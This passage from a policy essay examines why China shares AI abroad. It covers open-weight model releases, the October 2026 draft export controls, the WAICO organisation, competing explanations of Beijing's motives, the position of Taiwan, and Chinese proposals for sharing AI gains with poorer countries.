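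The ministry also told Xinhua that it would give extra support to technology exports between WAICO members for capacity building, technology sharing and joint work on rules. A ministry in Laos that wants a Chinese company to install a restricted model might therefore get it sooner than one in a country outside WAICO. The WAICO agreement itself does not include this advantage. Even with easier permission, the Lao ministry still needs a company willing to supply the model at a price Laos can pay.

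In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke concludes that Beijing is not cutting off the supply of open models now but is making clear that it can. That seems right, and Beijing's ability to cut off the supply matters more to a start-up abroad. Since October, the start-up has had to consider whether the ministry will keep approving releases, in addition to whether a Chinese company will keep publishing its models.

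### Whether publication would survive a lead

Open release very probably reaches more people than any other way China shares AI. If one in a thousand Qwen downloads led to real use in a developing country, that would be a million uses, 200 times the number of training places Xi offered in July 2026. Users don't need an invitation from an embassy, and developers in Taiwan or the United States can download the files as freely as those in Cambodia. People who never use a Chinese model may also benefit because, as Webster notes, cheap open models put pressure on the big American companies' prices.

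American companies also publish open-weight models, although Webster writes that they keep even their trailing models closed. OpenAI published two under Apache 2.0 in August 2025, and Google has long published its small Gemma models. Both companies keep their best models closed, as Alibaba does. The main difference is that DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot have published models at or near the top of their range.

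Sceptics can accept all of this and still doubt that it will last, because publishing weights suits a company that is behind. It brings a little-known laboratory attention, recruits and investors it could not otherwise get. American chip controls also leave Chinese laboratories short of computing power, so they give up little when foreign hosts serve customers the laboratories couldn't have served. A company that is clearly ahead has less reason to publish, because it is already famous, it can probably afford more chips, and each rival host takes sales from it.

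The government's reasons may last longer. Creemers believes China wants to create overseas markets for its technology by getting the rest of the world to adopt its models. Schaefer sees an opportunity for China to make other countries dependent on it while there are no cheap, open American alternatives. Either aim would give Beijing a reason to keep some models open even after a Chinese company had taken the lead. But Beijing could achieve both with models a generation behind the best, which is roughly what Alibaba offers now.

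The evidence from individual companies is mixed. Alibaba, which has the largest cloud business of the six, keeps its strongest models closed, as the sceptics' account would predict. Moonshot fits that account less well because it kept publishing after K3 made it famous, though it has also started to charge large hosts. The most important case, a Chinese laboratory clearly ahead of the Americans, has not yet occurred.

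The American company Meta shows how a developer's support for open models can weaken. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued at length that open models were the way forward for the whole industry. A year later, after spending heavily on a new team to build superintelligence, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open. People who had built products on its Llama models could keep their copies, but they could not hold the company to his earlier argument.

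A laboratory could make a firmer promise at modest cost, for example by contracting with a foundation to publish the weights of every model within a year of first selling it. The laboratory would keep up to a year of exclusive revenue, and users would have a date to plan around. The promise would be worth most if the company made it now, while it is still behind and has little to lose. None of the six companies appears to have made such a promise. A company that did would still need an export licence for its best models if the October draft becomes law.

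## Competing explanations of China's position

China's pledges, plans and treaties leave open what a Chinese laboratory or ministry would do with a decisive lead in AI, so any forecast depends on why they share AI now. Officials in Beijing say the aim is to help poorer countries. Foreign analysts suspect that China wants to rewrite international norms, make other countries dependent on it or take customers from American companies. These explanations overlap, and several could be true at once.

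### The public goods account

In Xinhua's English text of his July 2026 speech, Xi described China as "always committed" to providing international public goods in AI. He presented WAICO as an answer to a call from the Global South and wanted help with capacity building to prevent a "new historical injustice".

Yao, at Fudan, fears that poorer countries will go on supplying data, buying finished products and following rules that others write. Yao argues that short courses and donated equipment won't change this, and wants China to help its partners build computing centres, train engineers and regulators, and develop models in their own languages. Yao also argues that China should attach no political conditions to this help and should leave its partners free to work with its rivals.

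Yao doesn't present any of this as selfless. The Fudan report describes open source as "a core advantage for Chinese enterprises going global", and an American critic might describe it the same way. But self-interest is compatible with providing public goods. The economist Mancur Olson pointed out in 1965 that one large member of a group may pay for a public good alone if its own share of the benefit exceeds the whole cost.

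Suppose that publishing a model costs a laboratory $100 million in lost sales but brings it $150 million in cloud business and investment. It will publish, and a clinic in Nepal will benefit, whatever the motive. If the laboratory then takes a large lead and publishing its next model would cost it $5 billion, it will probably stop unless the state covers the loss. Profitable sharing is therefore weak evidence of whether the laboratory or the state would share at a loss.

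### Norms, dependence and American markets

Basu thinks China wants other countries to adopt its state-controlled approach to governing AI, and compares this with the history of the internet. In the 1990s the United States promoted an open internet, and few countries wanted anything like China's censorship system. Now India and Indonesia, as well as Iran and Russia, block content or shut down networks. Basu accepts that they do so mostly for domestic reasons, which weakens the comparison as evidence of Chinese influence. But the change still gives Beijing a more receptive audience.

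On this account, China will use WAICO to agree on positions with its members and then take them to the UN. So far there is little sign of members keeping to a common position. Zambia, China's partner in the Group of Friends, abstained on Russia's UN draft in November 2026, although both countries had signed the WAICO agreement.

Kendra Schaefer's contribution to the DigiChina forum focuses more on technology than norms, and sees WAICO as a way to push developing countries onto Chinese chips, clouds and models. She thinks Beijing is betting that countries which can't afford the best American models and resent following other people's rules will be drawn to a Shanghai-based alternative. She notes that China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations had little success, and wants to see a broader range of members before calling WAICO a success.

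Open weights alone create only mild dependence. Singapore's national AI programme built its Southeast Asian language model on Meta's Llama, then moved to Alibaba's Qwen for the fourth version, according to Yao, and could presumably move again. Replacing a data centre's Huawei chips is much harder, because the government has already paid for them and engineers would have to adapt their software to different hardware. Schaefer's explanation therefore fits China's infrastructure exports better than its model releases.

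Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, worry mainly about American companies. Both are fellows at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, and Fedasiuk used to advise the State Department on China. They expect Chinese rules to spread with Chinese equipment. A ministry that buys its servers from Huawei and takes advice from Chinese consultants may copy Chinese regulations for convenience. They put Chinese investment and contracts in digital infrastructure at more than $22 billion across 106 countries since 2017.

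Under a Chinese technical standard called TC260-003, developers must check 4,000 items from each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5 percent contain "illegal and negative" information, which includes material the Communist Party dislikes. If Kenya, for example, adopted the same standard, Chinese companies would already comply, while an American company would have to build a separate model for Kenya, accept the censorship or leave the market.

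The weakest part of the argument is the step from buying Chinese equipment to copying Chinese rules. Wong and Fedasiuk mention joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia, but their main example of regulation hurting American companies is the European Union, which wrote its rules without Chinese help. They also concede that Chinese engagement may have been "more performative than substantive". A loss for an American company is not necessarily a loss for its customers. Kenyans would suffer from censorship but benefit from lower prices, and the two effects should be assessed separately.

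### Why governments take only part of the offer

Foreign leaders mostly praise China's offer in general terms. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan said he appreciated China's leadership and believed WAICO could become a leading institution in global AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The praise is unsurprising, since he was China's guest and Xinhua is its state news agency. His government's purchases are more informative. In November 2025, Kazakhstan agreed to a deal worth up to $2 billion for chips from Nvidia, the American market leader.

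Kenya has done much the same. It signed the WAICO agreement and has a data centre built by Huawei, but in May 2024 it also welcomed plans by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 for a $1 billion data centre. President William Ruto has said that Kenya faces neither East nor West but forward, where the opportunities are.

Other governments want to rely less on any foreign supplier. Brazil's AI plan rejects "digital colonialism", in Yao's summary, and sets aside 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) over four years. That total is around a hundred times the rough annual cost of the 5,000 training places Xi offered to developing countries. The African Union's 2024 strategy also stresses technological sovereignty. Both positions could lead governments to avoid Chinese suppliers as easily as American ones.

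Basu wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed Beijing's new institution. Twenty-nine states signed the WAICO agreement two months later, but his explanation of their caution still holds. He argued that many governments like China's emphasis on development and public order but also value human rights safeguards, and would rather deal with several powers than choose one. WAICO members can still deal with several powers, since they can buy from anyone and leave after a year. Countries can also use Chinese technology without joining. Neither Singapore nor the United Arab Emirates was among the first 37 signatories, but a university in the Emirates has built a reasoning model on Qwen.

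Small countries benefit from playing American and Chinese suppliers against each other. Washington has announced a "Tech Corps" of volunteers to help people abroad adopt American models, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, and Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* reports that Mark Zuckerberg has pledged "aggressive" pricing for Meta's first premium AI. But a small country such as Kenya has this leverage only while the race is close, because if either side took a decisive lead, Kenya could no longer threaten to buy something equally good from the other.

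### What each explanation predicts about a lead

These writers mostly discuss a China that is catching up, so the predictions in the table are inferences from their arguments. The table also includes a security explanation. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) suggests that Beijing saw Washington working with companies to control the release of dangerous models and wanted a similar power.

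| Explanation | Likely use of a decisive lead | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods (Xi, Yao) | Keep publishing the best models and supply computing power to poorer countries | Withholding a model that China could safely share |
| Norms (Basu) | Ration access, with better terms for governments that accept Chinese rules | Equal terms for governments that oppose those rules |
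| Dependence (Schaefer) | Give away older models and sell the best through Chinese clouds | Helping customers move to other suppliers |
| Market share (Wong and Fedasiuk) | Sell complete packages wherever American firms compete | Turning away paying customers for political reasons |
| Security (Trivium China) | Decide model by model what foreigners may have | Publishing a model with serious military uses |

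Most of what China does now is consistent with every explanation. A government would run workshops, donate weather systems, found an organisation in Shanghai and let its companies publish models while those companies were behind, whether it wanted to help, gain influence or win customers. The draft export controls of October 2026 are better evidence for telling the explanations apart, because they force the government to choose what to hold back.

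Some of the choices favour openness. Security alone does not easily explain the near-automatic approval for open-source releases, and the exemption for paid interfaces and apps suits a country that wants to sell. However, a commerce ministry spokesperson said that the ministries would remove technologies from the catalogue once they were no longer advanced. The controls are therefore meant to track China's technological lead, restricting whatever is most valuable at the time and lifting the restrictions later.

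The state-linked account Yuyuan Tantian defended the draft in a long post, carried in 华尔街见闻's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*. It says China's technical thresholds do not discriminate, and contrasts them with an American rule of January 2025 that sorted countries into groups for access to chips and some model weights. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025. Yet the same post promises easier technology exports among WAICO members. Any state may apply to join, so this isn't a political test in itself, but a government that stays out for political reasons would have lower priority. The account also hopes that China's rules will spread through multilateral bodies and give it more say in global technology, which is close to Basu's reading.

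Solar power shows how China behaves in an industry it already dominates. The October draft from China's Ministry of Commerce covers 12 solar technologies as well as the 23 in AI. It would ban exports of the technology for making perovskite cells, a promising new type of solar cell in which Chinese companies lead. The draft also covers key manufacturing equipment, but not finished panels. An anonymous solar executive quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) described the strategy as opening up mature technologies while safeguarding advanced ones.

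Chinese solar exports have worked out rather well for people abroad. Pakistan bought about 17 gigawatts of Chinese panels in 2024, by the energy think tank Ember's count, because they were cheap, though nobody had promised to supply them. But an installed panel keeps working if relations with China deteriorate, whereas paid access to an AI model can be cut off. Beijing would also have more reason to guard a leading AI model than a leading solar cell, because the model could be used to find weaknesses in a foreign army's software.

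On this evidence, a Chinese company that took a decisive lead would most likely sell access widely, publish models after better ones had replaced them, and need the state's permission to hand over its newest weights. The state would probably approve transfers to friendly governments sooner. The company and the state might well disagree, since the company would lose revenue from every customer the state turned away. Semafor notes that restricting access would also undermine Beijing's case for Chinese models as a development tool. That may matter less to a government that no longer has serious competitors.

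None of the explanations predicts that China would pay out part of its gains in cash, although Beijing can get money from rich technology companies. In 2021, when Xi was campaigning for "common prosperity", Alibaba and Tencent each pledged 100 billion yuan, then about $15 billion, for social causes. For Alibaba this was roughly two thirds of a year's profit. The government obtained the pledges through political pressure, without a contract or a published schedule of rates, and the money was overwhelmingly for people in China. A Chinese leader could probably raise money for foreigners in the same way, but would have to explain the choice to Chinese citizens.

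Washington and Beijing now have a forum where they could discuss such a deal. They set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI in September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). However, the dialogue's stated focus is catastrophic risk, and dividing future wealth would be a much larger subject.

### Sovereignty and the people governments represent

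Chinese texts usually give the right to benefit from AI to countries. Under the 2023 initiative, all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system, and suppliers should respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws. This gives a small state some protection, because China is promising not to demand elections or a particular economic policy in return for a data centre. Yao would go further and let each partner choose its own system of AI regulation.

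The people living under that government get no corresponding protection. Suppose an interior ministry buys a Chinese facial recognition camera network. The police can use it to find a missing child or to identify everyone at a demonstration, and if both uses are legal, a supplier following the 2023 initiative should support both. The Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank critical of Beijing, argues that China's state-centred approach to AI governance weakens the protection of rights. Western donors have sometimes tried to address this by attaching human rights conditions to aid, but they apply the conditions unevenly, and recipient governments often resent them.

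Even a well-meaning recipient government may pass on little of the benefit. Officials usually attend the workshops, and their ministries decide which projects to request, so capital cities can easily benefit before villages do. Some Chinese projects do aim to reach people in rural or remote areas. Yao describes a joint laboratory in Brazil's dry northeast that works on machinery and AI for family farms rather than large estates, and courses for 125 Colombian teachers, many from remote areas. China's science ministry also plans to run AI weather forecasting in at least six countries, covering areas with a combined 10 million people, though farmers there will benefit little if the warnings don't reach their phones.

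The way China shares AI matters as much as its reasons for sharing it. Two governments must agree to provide a weather forecasting system or a place on a training course, but people can download a published model without either government's agreement, although either can try to block the website. Open weights can therefore reach a journalist in exile or a farmers' cooperative that no ministry would have nominated for a course.

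### Taiwan and countries that recognise it

Johanna Costigan used the language model that Taiwan is developing to illustrate her doubts about China's promise of equality. The model draws on the Taiwanese government's data, the languages of ethnic minorities and the traditional Chinese characters that mainland China has largely replaced. Chinese officials encourage similar aims in Laos, but Costigan doubts they would do so in Taiwan.

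Her example is a conjecture, and she reports no request from Taiwan and no refusal from China. Taiwan's government also doesn't want much of what China offers. It barred its agencies from using DeepSeek in early 2025, and its earlier public model, TAIDE, was built on Meta's Llama. Only states can join WAICO, and Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, so Taiwan's 23 million people would probably be represented there only by Beijing, which they did not elect.

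People in this position may have to find another way to get access, as happened with Covid-19 vaccines. In 2021, the Taiwanese government's purchase of vaccine from the German company BioNTech fell through. The government blamed Chinese interference, which Beijing denied. Two Taiwanese technology companies and a Buddhist charity then bought 15 million doses through BioNTech's partner in Shanghai and donated them.

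The evidence is firmer for countries that recognise Taiwan. In June 2025 China offered tariff-free trade to the 53 African countries with which it has diplomatic relations. The only African country it left out was Eswatini, a poor country of just over a million people, because it recognises Taiwan. The offer concerned trade rather than AI, but it shows that China will exclude a whole population over its government's foreign policy, which is hard to reconcile with help free of political conditions.

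Access to Xi's planned AI centres will soon show whether the same applies to AI. Eswatini belongs to the African Union, and Paraguay and Guatemala, which also recognise Taiwan, belong to the Latin American grouping CELAC. The public goods account will look stronger if engineers from these countries can use the centres on equal terms, whereas excluding them would mean that China is rationing access by diplomatic alignment.

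### Chinese proposals for sharing the gains

Yao's report contains two proposals that go beyond current Chinese policy. In the first, technologically advanced countries would provide developing countries with computing power over international networks as assistance, so that a university in Dhaka could train a model on chips in Guizhou. Yao contrasts this with joint funding, in which both sides pay for a regional data centre. The proposal treats computing power as a public good but does not specify how much each country would give. Since chips are scarce, someone would have to decide whether the university or a paying customer got priority.

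The other proposal concerns data. Yao criticises a pattern in which poorer countries contribute data and richer ones collect the value, and wants rules that let the contributors "capture data value". If a Chinese company trained a diagnostic model on scans from Kenyan hospitals, for example, the hospitals might receive a royalty, a discount or a copy of the model. This is the closest the Fudan report comes to dividing revenue, but it offers no formula. The payment would also depend on what a country contributed, so a country with few digital records would receive little.

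Yao released the report at a forum of the 2026 World AI Conference and is secretary general of a Fudan centre that has helped run training courses for the science ministry. The report's ideas therefore have a decent chance of reaching officials, but that does not make them policy.

Two other Chinese academics, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, were among the 39 members of the UN advisory body that recommended a global AI fund in 2024. They served as individuals and did not commit China to contribute to the fund.

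People in the laboratories have talked more about lost jobs. Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, told a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025 that AI could take over most human work within 10 to 20 years, and that technology companies would then need to act as society's "defenders". He did not say whether that would involve handing over profits, or which countries he had in mind.

Kai-Fu Lee, who later founded 01.AI, had discussed the international side of this in a New York Times article in June 2017, when he ran an investment firm in Beijing. He expected American and Chinese companies to earn most of the profits from AI, and thought other countries would lose jobs without being able to tax those companies. These countries would have to negotiate with the United States or China, whichever supplied their AI, and would receive welfare subsidies in return for letting the supplier's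 companies keep profiting from their users. Lee feared this future, in which most of the world would depend economically on one of the two countries.

It is still one of the few accounts by a Chinese AI founder in which AI profits lead to payments across borders. It also includes a way to enforce those payments, since a country that stopped receiving subsidies could shut the companies out. India could make that threat credibly because it has 1.4 billion potential users. Lesotho has just over two million, and if its hospitals and schools already ran on a company's AI, shutting that company out would hurt Lesotho far more than the company.
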